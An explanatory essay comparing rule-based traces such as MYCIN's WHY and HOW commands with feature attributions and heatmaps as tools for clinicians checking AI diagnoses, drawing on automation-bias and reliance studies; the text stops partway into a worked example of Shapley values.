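# Whether Rule-Based or Model-Based Explanations Let Clinicians Oversee AI Diagnoses

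## What a clinician must do to oversee an AI diagnosis

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician advice about a particular patient. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (Hildt, 2025) gives diagnosis, drug dosing and predicting a tumour's response to chemotherapy as examples. The clinician can normally reject the advice and remains responsible for the decision. Many systems also display an explanation, in the hope that seeing the grounds for a recommendation will let the clinician tell when it is wrong. Researchers disagree about whether explanations do this and which kinds come closest.

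Suppose a 70-year-old man arrives at an emergency department coughing and short of breath, and a physician orders a chest X-ray. The software combines the image with his temperature and blood results and returns "pneumonia". The physician has a few minutes to accept or reject that diagnosis, and nobody will know for days whether it is correct. If it is, he needs antibiotics soon. If the haze on the X-ray is instead fluid from a failing heart, antibiotics won't help him, and he will go without the drugs that would clear the fluid until somebody notices the error.

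### What the explanation might look like

A rule-based explanation explains a diagnosis with if-then rules. Next to the word "pneumonia", for example, the screen could display "if one lower lung looks hazy and the temperature is above 38 °C, then pneumonia". When the system actually applied the rules shown, the display is a rule trace. But engineers can also fit rules afterwards to imitate a system that works quite differently, and the two kinds of explanation look alike on the screen.

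The screen could instead display a list of numbers: white cell count +0.31, haze in the lower lung +0.24, swollen ankles −0.08. Each number is a feature attribution, a score showing how much that input moved the prediction. Feature attributions drawn over an image as patches of colour form a heatmap, or saliency map. Feature attributions are the most common model-based explanations, meaning explanations computed from a learned statistical model. (Older writing on medical AI often used "model-based" for reasoning from a causal model of the disease, which is not the sense used here.) Other systems display similar past cases or a paragraph of written reasoning.

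Most heatmaps are post-hoc explanations, meaning that a separate method produces them after the model has made its prediction. Hildt contrasts such methods with models that are explainable by design, including decision trees, rule-based learners and logistic regression. A readable model is one of these that is small enough for a person to follow its whole calculation, so the calculation is itself the explanation. A post-hoc explanation can differ from the model's calculation. For example, LIME, a widely used post-hoc method, fits a simple model to a complicated model's behaviour around a single case, and Hildt points out that the simple model may not accurately represent the inner workings of the original.

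Suppose the heatmap for the man's X-ray highlights his lower right lung, where any physician would look for pneumonia, but the model actually based its prediction on a small label that the hospital's portable X-ray machine prints in the corner of the image. (Portable machines are used for the sickest patients, so a model can learn that the label and pneumonia tend to occur together.) The heatmap is plausible, meaning that it seems right to its reader, but it is not faithful, because it doesn't show what produced the output. A faithful heatmap would have highlighted the label, and seeing something so absurd would have given the physician the best reason to doubt the advice.

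Calling an explanation "rule-based" or "model-based" doesn't establish whether it is faithful to the system. Rules fitted to an existing system can describe it inaccurately, while the attributions for a simple additive score can be exact.

### Five steps, and where an explanation could help

In clinical practice, overseeing an AI diagnosis involves five steps. The physician forms a view of the case, notices that the AI's advice may be wrong, finds out why, overrides it, and takes responsibility for the result.

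An explanation does little to help a clinician form her own first view, because it arrives with the advice, and it may even get in the way. Sánchez (2026) describes two opposite habits in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning. In one, the clinician decides what she suspects before looking at the software's answer, weighs that answer alongside the other evidence, and investigates when it conflicts with her own view. In the other, she starts from the software's answer and defers to it whenever they differ. Sánchez presents these as the ends of a scale, and nobody has measured where real clinicians fall on it. How the software presents its advice probably matters a good deal, though. If "pneumonia" is already on the screen when the clinician opens the image, she never sees the image without that suggestion.

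People mostly hope that explanations will help the clinician notice when a diagnosis is wrong. If she already suspected heart failure and the system's diagnosis differs, the disagreement is itself a warning. If she had no strong view, the explanation might reveal a problem, such as a rule based on a temperature of 39 °C when the nurse recorded 36.8 °C. This only works when the error shows in the explanation. A system can weigh all the right findings sensibly and still be wrong, because some patients with heart failure do have a fever and a raised white count. In that case, even a perfectly faithful explanation will look fine.

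It also works poorly for what the system leaves out. Adnan Taib's group at the University of Nottingham tracked the eyes of ten breast-screening readers reading mammograms. When the AI missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, they looked less often and more briefly at the cases that contained cancer. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors. Still, when the system raises no alert, the reader has no recommendation to question and usually no explanation either.

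A clinician who disagrees with the software must also find out why, because she may well be the one who is wrong. In a randomized trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored a median of 76%, those without it 74%, and GPT-4 on its own scored 92%. The trial did not establish why access to GPT-4 helped the physicians so little, but they may have dismissed correct suggestions that went against their first impressions. An explanation could help by showing where the clinician and the software disagree. How much it helps presumably depends on how easily she can check what it displays. She can verify a recorded temperature in seconds, but she cannot verify a weight of +0.31 on the white cell count.

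A clinician who notices that an AI is wrong may still not override it. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a simulation in which radiology residents graded breast images on BI-RADS, the standard scale for categorizing breast-imaging findings, and chose what to do next for the patient. When the AI's risk estimate was wrong but residents identified the true category, they still changed the patient's management to follow the estimate 19.4% of the time. They chose the wrong category but the right management in 4.3% of evaluations. A better account of what was in the image would not obviously have helped the residents who followed a wrong estimate after reading the image correctly. They seem to have lacked the confidence to act on their own reading, although some may have thought that following the estimate was the safer mistake.

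Last, the physician is accountable for the result, even when she rejects the AI's advice. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports research finding that doctors who do so could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. An explanation can give her a reason to record in the notes beyond "the system recommended it". If the explanation is unfaithful, she will record a reason that had nothing to do with the recommendation.

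### Four outcomes, and why accuracy can mislead

The AI's advice can be right or wrong, and the clinician can accept or reject it, which makes four possible outcomes. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) base their analysis in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* on these four. When the question has only two answers, such as pneumonia or no pneumonia, the clinician reaches the right decision by accepting right advice or rejecting wrong advice.

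Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is under-reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, uses a definition that requires people to tell right advice from wrong and act accordingly. The residents who graded the image correctly but then followed the AI's wrong advice would not meet this definition.

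Under-reliance also occurs, though it gets less attention. In Copenhagen, researchers built a model that analyzed emergency calls and alerted the dispatcher when it detected a likely cardiac arrest. On recorded calls, it detected more arrests than dispatchers did, and faster. But in a randomized trial on live calls, dispatchers who received the alerts did not recognize significantly more arrests than those who didn't. The alerts came with no explanation, and Hildt thinks this could have contributed. However, the model also raised a fair number of false alarms, and no study has examined the dispatchers' reasons.

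How often clinicians agree with an AI is a poor measure of how often their decisions are correct. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine a system that is right in 7 cases out of 10. A person who accepts 7 of its 10 recommendations, a 70% agreement rate, could be right in all 10 cases if those 7 are the correct ones, but is right in only 4 if they include all three errors.

The main measure of oversight is the error-catching rate, the share of wrong recommendations that the clinician rejects. It should be read alongside the share of right recommendations she accepts, since a clinician who rejected everything would catch every error. Final accuracy combines the two rates, so it can hide a decline in oversight. In an invented example with 100 patients, the AI is right in 80 cases, and rejecting wrong advice always leads to the right diagnosis.

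| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice, accepted | 76 | 80 |
| Right advice, rejected | 4 | 0 |
| Wrong advice, accepted | 12 | 15 |
| Wrong advice, rejected | 8 | 5 |
| Final diagnoses that are right | 84 | 85 |
| Error-catching rate | 40% | 25% |

With explanations, the clinicians caught 5 errors instead of 8, so they became worse at the job the hospital put them there to do. Accuracy still rose by one diagnosis across these 100 patients, but only because the clinicians stopped rejecting good advice. A trial that measured only accuracy would show this improvement but would not show that the clinicians caught fewer errors.

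The arithmetic behind this is simple. Let p be the share of cases in which the AI is right, a the share of right advice that clinicians accept, and c the error-catching rate. Then

accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × c.

Each percentage point gained in a makes up for four points lost in c when p is 80%, and for nineteen when p is 95%. So the better the AI, the less a fall in error-catching lowers overall accuracy.

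The benefit of explanations also depends on the AI staying as accurate as it was. If the hospital buys new scanners and the system's accuracy falls to 60%, clinicians who keep accepting and rejecting its diagnoses at the same rates would reach 73 right diagnoses in 100 without explanations and 70 with them. The two results are equal when the AI is right 75% of the time. In this example, the explanations do harm when the system has become worse and nobody has noticed yet, which is when catching errors matters most.

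When there are many possible diagnoses, a physician can correctly reject an AI's diagnosis of pneumonia and then choose another wrong one. Assuming that every correct rejection leads to the right diagnosis therefore overestimates clinicians' accuracy.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in an experiment with used cars. In the experiment, 240 lay people judged whether asking prices were reasonable, with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Some participants saw only the AI's overall verdict. Others also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the car's specifications, each with a written explanation. Accuracy was 61.8% with the overall verdict alone and 66.9% with the fuller display. Participants with the fuller display accepted more of the right advice (77.4% against 67.8%) and overrode less of the wrong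 advice (35.4% against 43.8%). The experiment was too small to establish the second difference, since behaviour on the wrong-advice cases did not differ detectably across the four versions tested. The first difference was enough to account for the gain in accuracy, and the paper concludes that the fuller displays did not help people tell good advice from bad. Both groups would have scored higher, at 75%, if they had accepted all the advice.

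### Automation bias

Clinicians accept wrong advice from an AI partly for ordinary reasons, such as not knowing the disease. The reason specific to automated advice is automation bias, the tendency to accept such advice and discount evidence against it. Researchers described this bias first in aviation and later in clinical decision support.

Sánchez regards a mammography experiment as the clearest estimate of the size of automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (*Radiology*, May 2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale with help from what the radiologists thought was a new AI product. The researchers simulated the AI, which let them control when it was wrong. Its suggestions for the first 10 images were all correct, to build the radiologists' trust. Of the next 40 suggestions, 12 were wrong.

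Inexperienced readers gave the correct grade 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. The rate fell from 81.3% to 24.8% for moderately experienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% for very experienced readers. The inexperienced readers had been reading mammograms for about five months on average, and the very experienced readers for almost eleven years. The inexperienced readers were also the most easily swayed by suggestions that overstated the BI-RADS category. Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment* reports that they gave the supposed AI a median rating of nine out of ten for accuracy and themselves a two for skill, which may explain part of this.

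The radiologists never graded the images without advice, so the drop from 79.7% to 19.8% compares good advice with bad advice. Some of the 79.7% must be due to the good advice, and unaided readers might have scored anywhere between the two figures. BI-RADS also has more than two categories, so a reader could reject the suggestion and still choose a wrong grade. The 19.8% therefore probably understates how often readers rejected bad advice. The suggestions were wrong in 12 of 40 cases, far more often than they would be from a system in clinical use. No patient's care depended on the answers, and only five of the readers were very experienced. The experiment is good evidence that radiologists at every level are susceptible to bad advice, but it gives little indication of how often this happens in a working clinic.

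The readers also had more than a category to work from. Pictures accompanying *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the journal's publisher, RSNA, show a heatmap that could be turned on or off. Dratsch and colleagues did not set out to compare readings with and without the heatmap, so their results cannot show whether it made the wrong suggestions easier or harder to resist.

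Researchers can supply the missing baseline by recording what the clinician thinks before the advice appears. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts over-reliance only where the user started with the right answer, received wrong advice and switched, which leaves out people who would have gone wrong on their own. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Aubreville, 2026) uses a similar count in an experiment where 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in samples, once alone and once with AI support. Wrong advice overturned correct first judgments at a rate of 7%, but the experts still performed better overall with the AI. This rate is much lower than any in the mammography experiment, partly because it measures something narrower.

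Warnings and training may not be enough to keep clinicians from following an AI's mistakes. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites work on chest X-rays in which clinicians, including experts, followed incorrect AI advice even after being told that the system was unreliable. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy, but those who received deliberately flawed suggestions from a language model still reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered ones. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so the course may still have helped somewhat. The problem may not be specific to AI. In another experiment, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was attributed to an AI or to a human expert.

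Clinicians who form their own view before seeing an AI's answer can still be swayed when that answer is wrong. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a study by Filippo Pesapane's group in Milan that tested something close to this. Six radiologists read 200 mammograms, and the researchers shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category. When the radiologists saw the AI's answer first, they followed the wrong recommendation in 65 of 180 cases, or 36.1% (17.8% when a heatmap accompanied it). When they committed to their own reading first, they still revised it towards the wrong recommendation in 61 of 180. The two counts measure slightly different mistakes, and a gap of four cases among six readers at one hospital is too small to show much about whether the order matters.

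## The case for showing the rules, and what rules leave out

The oldest way to let a physician question a computer's advice is to show her the rules behind it. The classic example is MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford University developed in the 1970s to advise on serious infections such as meningitis and bacteraemia (bacteria in the blood). The physician answered its questions about the patient and the laboratory cultures, and MYCIN listed the bacteria most likely to be responsible and recommended antibiotics. She could interrupt at any question to ask for its reasons.

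This facility began as a debugging aid. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, Edward Shortliffe, one of MYCIN's developers, added a command that displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP so the team could find mistakes. The team then realized that physicians could use the same display if the rules were in English.

### Rules, goals and the WHY command

MYCIN eventually had about 500 rules. Van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System* reproduces one with three conditions: the organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard laboratory stain), it is rod-shaped, and it is anaerobic, meaning it cannot grow where there is oxygen. If all three hold, there is suggestive evidence, with a strength of 0.6, that the organism is *Bacteroides*.

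MYCIN worked backwards from the question it had to answer, a method called backward chaining. To identify an organism, it retrieved every rule with a conclusion about identity and tested each rule's conditions. If a condition depended on a missing fact, finding that fact became a new goal, with its own rules to try. If those rules could not supply it, MYCIN asked the physician, and if she didn't know, it ignored the rule that needed the fact. Because its questions came from rules it was trying to apply, MYCIN could answer "why do you ask?" by displaying the rule.

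MYCIN also kept a record of the consultation, which Scott, Clancey and colleagues call the history tree in *Methods for Generating Explanations*. Each node is a goal and lists the question MYCIN asked or the rules it tried, with the reason for any rule that failed. The command WHY moves up the tree from a question to the goal behind it, and HOW moves down from a conclusion to the rules or answers that support it.

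In their published example, the fifteenth question of a consultation is whether the patient acquired the infection in hospital. Instead of answering, the physician types WHY. MYCIN prints its interpretation of her question and then Rule 037, separating the conditions that already hold from the one still open. The conditions that already hold are that the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative, meaning that it can grow with or without oxygen. If the patient also did not acquire the infection in hospital, there is strong evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes *E. coli*, and weak evidence (0.1) that it is *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*.

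She types WHY again, and the explanation moves up one level. MYCIN is determining the organism's category because Rule 003 uses it to identify the organism. The blood culture came from a normally sterile source, so any member of the category that matches the organism's oxygen use and cell arrangement becomes a candidate, with a strength of 0.9.

Then she goes down the tree and asks HOW the program established that the organism is facultative. Rule 027 gave evidence of 0.8 for facultative and 0.2 for anaerobic. When she asks the same about the gram stain, the answer is "You said so", with the number of the question where she typed the result. If she had misread the laboratory report, she could find the mistake here.

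This exchange takes place before MYCIN reaches a diagnosis, so the physician can correct a wrong input while she has no answer to defer to.

After the consultation she could also ask about diagnoses that MYCIN had not made. In one of van Melle's examples, a user asks why it ruled out streptococcus. The reply shows that Rule 033 could have identified the organism as streptococcus but failed because the organism was not round.

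### How the certainty factors work

The numbers in these rules are certainty factors. Shortliffe explains in *Details of the Consultation System* that they run from −1 (certainly false) through 0 (no evidence, or evidence equally balanced for and against) to +1 (certainly true). Every rule that draws an uncertain conclusion has one, and so does every fact that MYCIN stores about the patient.

A rule's premise takes the value of its weakest condition, and MYCIN multiplies that value by the strength of the rule. In the hospital example, if the physician is sure of the stain, the shape and where the infection began, those conditions hold at 1. The organism is facultative only with certainty 0.8, so the whole premise holds at 0.8. Rule 037 also has a strength of 0.8, which gives

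0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64

as the certainty that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae. The WHY display showed the rule's own 0.8, so the physician would have to do this multiplication herself to see that the conclusion is weaker than the rule.

Certainty falls along a chain of rules. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter by MYCIN's developers, gives an example of a chain whose rules have strengths of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.7. Even if the first fact is certain, the final conclusion has a certainty of only 0.196. MYCIN treats a value of 0.2 or less as not known, so it would disregard this conclusion.

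When two rules separately support the same conclusion with strengths X and Y, *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* gives the combined certainty as

X + Y × (1 − X).

Two rules that give support of 0.4 and 0.3 therefore combine to give 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.58. The second rule adds 30% of the 0.6 remaining between the first rule's support and 1, and the order of the rules doesn't affect the total.

MYCIN originally subtracted the evidence against a conclusion from the evidence for it. If eight or nine rules had raised a diagnosis to 0.999, a single opposing rule of strength 0.8 lowered it to 0.199, just below the threshold, and MYCIN dropped it. To fix this, from about 1977 the program divided the difference by one minus the smaller of the two values, which kept the same diagnosis at about 0.99.

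A certainty factor looks like a probability but isn't one. *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* shows that the original definition of the factors was inconsistent with the formulas MYCIN used to combine them. Heckerman and Shortliffe, in *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, later recommended belief networks, which use probabilities to represent the links between findings and diseases.

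### Checking the computation against the patient

The strongest argument for a rule trace is that it consists of the rules the system ran. A physician can check each condition against the patient, the chart or the laboratory report, and if one is false, part of the advice depends on something false. The same can't be assumed of rules fitted afterwards to imitate an opaque model, because the model didn't run them.

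Even MYCIN's trace did not quite show the whole computation. The explanation program could read the medical rules directly, but not the interpreter, the code that selected which rules to try and when. Scott and her colleagues write that programmers built their own knowledge of the interpreter into the explanation routines. A change to the interpreter could therefore have made some explanations wrong until somebody updated those routines.

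Physicians said they wanted explanations. In *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, a survey first published in 1981, Teach and Shortliffe asked 146 physicians to rate 15 possible demands on a computer consultant from −2 to +2. The ability to explain its advice scored highest, at 1.42, ahead of being available at any time and place, at 1.14. Never making a wrong diagnosis scored −0.45, and the only demand that scored lower, at −0.80, was that the system should become the standard for acceptable medical practice.

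The −0.45 doesn't mean that these physicians were indifferent to accuracy, because the statement they rejected was that a system should *never* be wrong. Their two answers are consistent, since a physician who expects a system to make mistakes will want a way to spot them. But 85 of the 146 had signed up for a Stanford course on medical computing, and the other 61 were the 41% who replied to a mailing to Stanford's faculty and affiliated physicians. Most had also never used the kind of system they were rating. The survey shows what they thought they would want, and physicians who want explanations may not catch more errors when they have them.

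MYCIN's formal evaluation also did not show whether WHY and HOW helped anyone reject a bad prescription, because the evaluators saw only prescriptions. Eight infectious-disease specialists from outside Stanford reviewed ten meningitis cases, each with ten prescriptions: MYCIN's, the treatment the patient had actually received, and those of seven Stanford physicians and a medical student. MYCIN's advice did impressively well. Without knowing which prescription was whose, the specialists rated MYCIN's acceptable 65% of the time, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for the five faculty members.

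MYCIN never entered routine clinical practice. A consultation required typing answers to about fifty questions, and MYCIN's developers came to believe that good advice was not enough if the system did not suit how physicians worked.

### Readable models and the asthma rule

MYCIN's developers got their rules by interviewing experts. Researchers today more often have a program learn rules from patient records, and the argument for showing the computation now concerns these learned rules. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known version of that argument in 2019, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*.

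Rudin argues that a post-hoc explanation cannot match an opaque model in every case. If it did, the hospital could use the explanation as the model and discard the original. The explanation must therefore be wrong about some patients, and the clinician has no way of knowing which. Rudin recommends that hospitals use a readable model from the start. She disputes the usual objection that readable models are less accurate, arguing that the difference is often small or absent when the inputs are meaningful quantities such as age or blood pressure. Many different models usually fit such data about equally well, and some of them are likely to be simple.

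The argument depends on that last claim, and other advocates of readable rules are less optimistic about it. *Medical Heuristic Learning* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a persistent trade-off between accuracy and the ability to inspect a model. Rudin's answer is also most convincing for tables of data. MYCIN could use readable rules because a person had already described what was under the microscope in words such as "gram-negative" and "rod". A chest X-ray, by contrast, consists of pixels. A rule that begins "if one lower lung looks hazy" is easy to read, but if a neural network decides whether the lung looks hazy, the rule doesn't show how the network decided.

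Advocates most often cite a pneumonia example that Rich Caruana and colleagues recounted in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). In the 1990s, a research project trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. But a program that learned rules from the data produced the unexpected rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

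The rule described the data correctly. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to treat at home would have denied patients with asthma the intensive care that kept their death rate low. The neural networks had presumably learned the same pattern, but nobody could see it by inspecting them. The researchers judged the networks too risky for real patients and chose logistic regression, a simpler and less accurate method.

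Caruana and colleagues later trained a readable model on pneumonia data. It adds up a separate score for each finding and for some pairs of findings, and was about as accurate as the opaque methods they compared it with. It too learned that asthma lowers risk, but this time the researchers could see the asthma score on its own and delete it or have an expert correct it.

Researchers caught the asthma error while they were comparing models, before any clinician had used one on a patient. They had time to examine the whole model, ask physicians about anything strange and go back to the data to find out why. A clinician at the bedside would see the rule only when her patient had asthma, perhaps as one line among several. She might well object to it, or she might assume that the model had discovered something, particularly since the rule did hold in the records. The case is strong evidence that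 readable models help the people who build and approve a system, but much weaker evidence that they help a physician who has a few minutes to accept or reject one recommendation.

Early writing on explanation made a similar division between developers and users. *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, by Wallis and Shortliffe, lists four functions of a good explanation. The first is to help developers find errors while they are building the system. For users, explanations are supposed to show that the reasoning is logical, teach them something, and persuade them that unexpected advice is appropriate. Although persuasion helps when the advice is right, it also makes a physician more likely to accept wrong advice.

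Newer systems make readable rules easier to produce. Xu and colleagues built one in which a large language model writes the rules as a short computer program. The model starts from a statistical summary of the training data and from medical background that a language model supplies, including suggested thresholds. It then makes small edits in response to the program's errors, and the system keeps each valid version. The finished program either adds up points for each condition the patient meets or follows a branching series of tests, such as whether the patient is 65 or older and has a systolic blood pressure below 90.

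Xu and colleagues tested the method on data that included UK Biobank and a large database of intensive-care records. It was about as accurate as leading methods, and it did best when there were few patients to learn from or the outcome was rare. The language model is opaque, but it only writes the rules, and a person can read the program that makes the prediction. A reader can see that the program tests for a blood pressure below 90, but the test does not include the reason for choosing 90.

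### What Clancey found missing

William Clancey found that reasons were missing from MYCIN's rules when he tried to use them to teach medical students. He had expected the system's explanation facility to do much of the teaching, but it did little. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* traces the failure to knowledge that the people who wrote the rules had used but never written down.

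One MYCIN rule excludes the antibiotic tetracycline for patients under eight, because the drug binds to growing bones and teeth and permanently discolours the teeth. The rule doesn't include this reason, so WHY and HOW cannot display it. A physician needs the reason to know when to break the rule. If a child has an infection that could be fatal and tetracycline is the drug that would treat it, treating the infection matters more than preventing stained teeth.

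The steroids rule, Rule 543, has a similar gap. It points to *E. coli* (0.4) and two other bacteria when a patient with bacterial meningitis is taking corticosteroids and the evidence about the cause is only circumstantial. The rule makes sense because steroids weaken the immune system, which lets bacteria that normally live harmlessly in the body cause disease. MYCIN did not contain this explanation, and Clancey notes that its rules did not even state that *E. coli* is a bacterium.

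The trace also omits the diagnostic strategy. MYCIN asks whether the patient is an alcoholic before it asks about steroids only because it tries rules in numerical order, and the alcoholism rule, number 535, comes first. A student might wrongly suppose that alcoholism is the more important clue. Other orderings do reflect medical thinking. MYCIN establishes that the infection is meningitis before it considers whether the meningitis is bacterial, because its authors chose to work from general to specific. The trace does not distinguish this deliberate order from the accidental one.

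Conditions that look alike can also serve different purposes. The alcoholism rule requires the patient to be over 17 to keep MYCIN from asking whether a child is an alcoholic, but a reader checking the rule could easily mistake age for evidence about the infection.

Clancey was writing about students, and an experienced physician can supply many of these reasons herself. But he also found that physicians often could not justify rules they believed and followed, or could do so only slowly and tentatively, so it would be unfair to fault MYCIN for lacking reasons that experts often lack too. The missing reasons are still a problem for oversight, because the junior doctors who most need MYCIN's advice have to take the steroids rule on trust. Specialists can supply the reason for it, but they need the advice least.

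### Adding the medical reasons

Clancey's remedy was to record the missing knowledge. He wrote a program that restated MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis as steps in the course of an infection. For the alcoholism rule, it printed that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs and makes the patient more susceptible to infection. He also helped rebuild MYCIN as a new system, NEOMYCIN, which keeps its strategy in separate general rules such as "if there are unusual causes, then pursue them". The rebuilding took many hours with the people who wrote the original rules, who had to work out what those rules were for.

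William Swartout's XPLAIN, from the early 1980s, avoided this reconstruction. It produced a program that advised on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is dangerous in excess. Swartout gave XPLAIN a model of causes and effects and general principles of treatment, and an automatic "writer" constructed the program from them. Wallis and Shortliffe explain that the writer recorded its decisions, and XPLAIN could later use this record to generate explanations. When the program asked for a patient's calcium level, for example, it could explain that high calcium and digitalis both make the heart more prone to dangerous rhythms, so it would reduce the dose if calcium was high.

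Wallis and Shortliffe built a prototype in which many of the rules were causal links, and which adjusted its explanations to the user. In their example, a user who rates her own expertise at 3 out of 10 asks how an overactive parathyroid gland causes kidney stones. She learns that it raises calcium in the blood, which causes the stones. If she asks for more detail, the program adds that the gland's activity breaks down bone and that the extra calcium passes into the urine. A user who rates herself 7 and asks about the bone gets the cell biology. Wallis and Shortliffe meant the adjustment to be automatic because physicians had not wanted to do it themselves. MYCIN's WHY command could summarize several rules at once if the user typed a number for the level of detail, but people seldom used this option.

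These systems answer Clancey's complaint about medical reasons, but the reasons are not all equally reliable. In XPLAIN, the writer derived the advice program from the same medical model that the explanations describe, so the reasons helped produce the advice. Wallis and Shortliffe also let developers attach a short written justification to a rule when they chose not to spell out its mechanism. The program reasons with the rule and only prints the justification, which can be satisfying but false. Clancey mentions that medical students learned to associate low glucose in the spinal fluid with bacterial meningitis by imagining the bacteria eating the glucose. Biologists have discredited that account, but it still helps people remember a correct rule.

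Developers also cannot simply replace the rules with a causal model. Physicians cannot observe many of the steps in an infection, and Clancey found that they often work out how an organism entered the body only after they have identified it. They use the causal story to check whether a diagnosis makes sense, and a physician overseeing a system would probably want it for the same purpose.

### Which errors show up in a trace

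A rule trace is best at exposing a false input. One of Clancey's examples shows how much can depend on a single answer. MYCIN prompts the physician to say whether the patient is a compromised host (someone with weakened defences), and the physician answers no. Using Rule 343, MYCIN infers with complete certainty that the patient is not immunosuppressed, and from that it infers, using Rule 395 and again with certainty, that he is not receiving steroids. It therefore never prompts the physician about steroids, and the steroids rule cannot apply.

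If the patient was taking steroids and the physician hadn't thought of them as compromising his defences, the trace contains everything she needs to find the mistake. She can ask whether MYCIN considered steroids, how it concluded that he wasn't taking them, and which of her answers it used. But she must first think of steroids, and the printed recommendation would give her no particular reason to do so.

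A trace can also expose a rule that is sound in general but wrong for this patient, such as the tetracycline rule for a child with a life-threatening infection. The physician sees which rule excluded the drug and can decide to override it, though she has to supply the reason for the exception herself. The asthma rule is harder to reject, because it was true of past patients and the patient in front of her would meet its condition. She would need to know or guess how hospitals had treated the people in the data.

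The trace does not show when a rule is missing. Clancey describes an outbreak of meningitis in the San Francisco Bay Area caused by *Coccidioides*, a fungus normally found in California's San Joaquin Valley. Physicians expected to see it only in people who had been to the Valley, but freak winds had carried it to the Bay Area, and MYCIN had no rule for this. A physician who understood how the disease spreads could work out what had happened, but one who relied on the trace would have seen correct inputs and reasonable rules leading to some other organism. MYCIN could explain why it had ruled out streptococcus by citing the rule that failed, but it had no rule to cite for a possibility its developers had not foreseen.

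Wrong certainty factors are nearly as hard to detect, because the chart contains nothing to compare them with. The number may also reflect more than likelihood. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* gives the example of a rule about burned patients that favours *Pseudomonas* over other possible causes. The rule gives *Pseudomonas* extra weight because it is often fatal and resists common antibiotics. A physician reading the number cannot tell how much of it reflects likelihood and how much reflects the danger of missing the infection. In a 1976 exchange of messages among the developers, one of them passed on a Stanford specialist's warning that even if the experts there agreed on the right numbers, those on the East Coast probably would not.

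Individually reasonable numbers can also add up to an unreasonable total. If an expert thinks any of three findings supports a diagnosis with strength 0.5, MYCIN's developers could write one rule with three alternatives or three separate rules. When all three findings are present and certain, the single rule gives 0.5 and the separate rules give 0.875. In the same 1976 messages, Clancey objected to a colleague's use of many very weak rules because MYCIN would add up six small clues, whereas a doctor who saw them together might find the combination bizarre and want to know how it had come about.

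In MYCIN itself, these numerical errors often did little harm. In 1979, Clancey and Greg Cooper reran the ten meningitis cases after rounding the strength of every rule to a coarser scale. With steps of 0.2, the list of suspected organisms changed in three cases and the recommended treatment in none. When they allowed only 0, 0.5 and 1, the list changed in nine cases, but the treatment changed in only three. One antibiotic often covers several organisms, so MYCIN could be wrong about the organism and still recommend a suitable drug.

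A system that must name one diagnosis lacks this protection. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* concedes that MYCIN's method would have been open to doubt if the program had needed to pick the single best hypothesis by its certainty factor. If pneumonia scores 0.62 and heart failure 0.58, a small error in one rule's strength can reverse the order, and a physician who reads the trace will still find every rule sensible and every fact about her patient correct.

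## The case for showing which findings moved the prediction

A physician can read a rule and check its conditions against her patient, but most models that interpret X-rays contain no rules to read. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used a common type of neural network with 6,963,081 parameters, the numbers that a network adjusts during training. The network classifies an image by calculating a score from its pixels through multiplication and addition. A computer could print every step, and the printout would show exactly how the network calculated the score, but no step would correspond to a condition the physician could check, such as "the temperature is above 38 °C".

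Feature attributions show how much each input raised or lowered the result, but not how the model calculated it. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a method that approximates a complicated model's prediction as a starting value plus one score for each input. *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* (Wang, Song and Wang, 2026) describes SHAP as the dominant explanation method in anesthesiology.

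### Shapley values: dividing up a prediction

SHAP calculates its scores with a formula that the economist Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among its contributors.

A hypothetical model predicts pneumonia from two findings, fever and an infiltrate (a hazy patch in the lung on an X-ray). The predicted risk is 10% with neither finding, 20% with fever alone, 30% with an infiltrate alone and 60% with both. A patient has both, and the physician wants to know how much each finding contributed to the rise from 10% to 60%.

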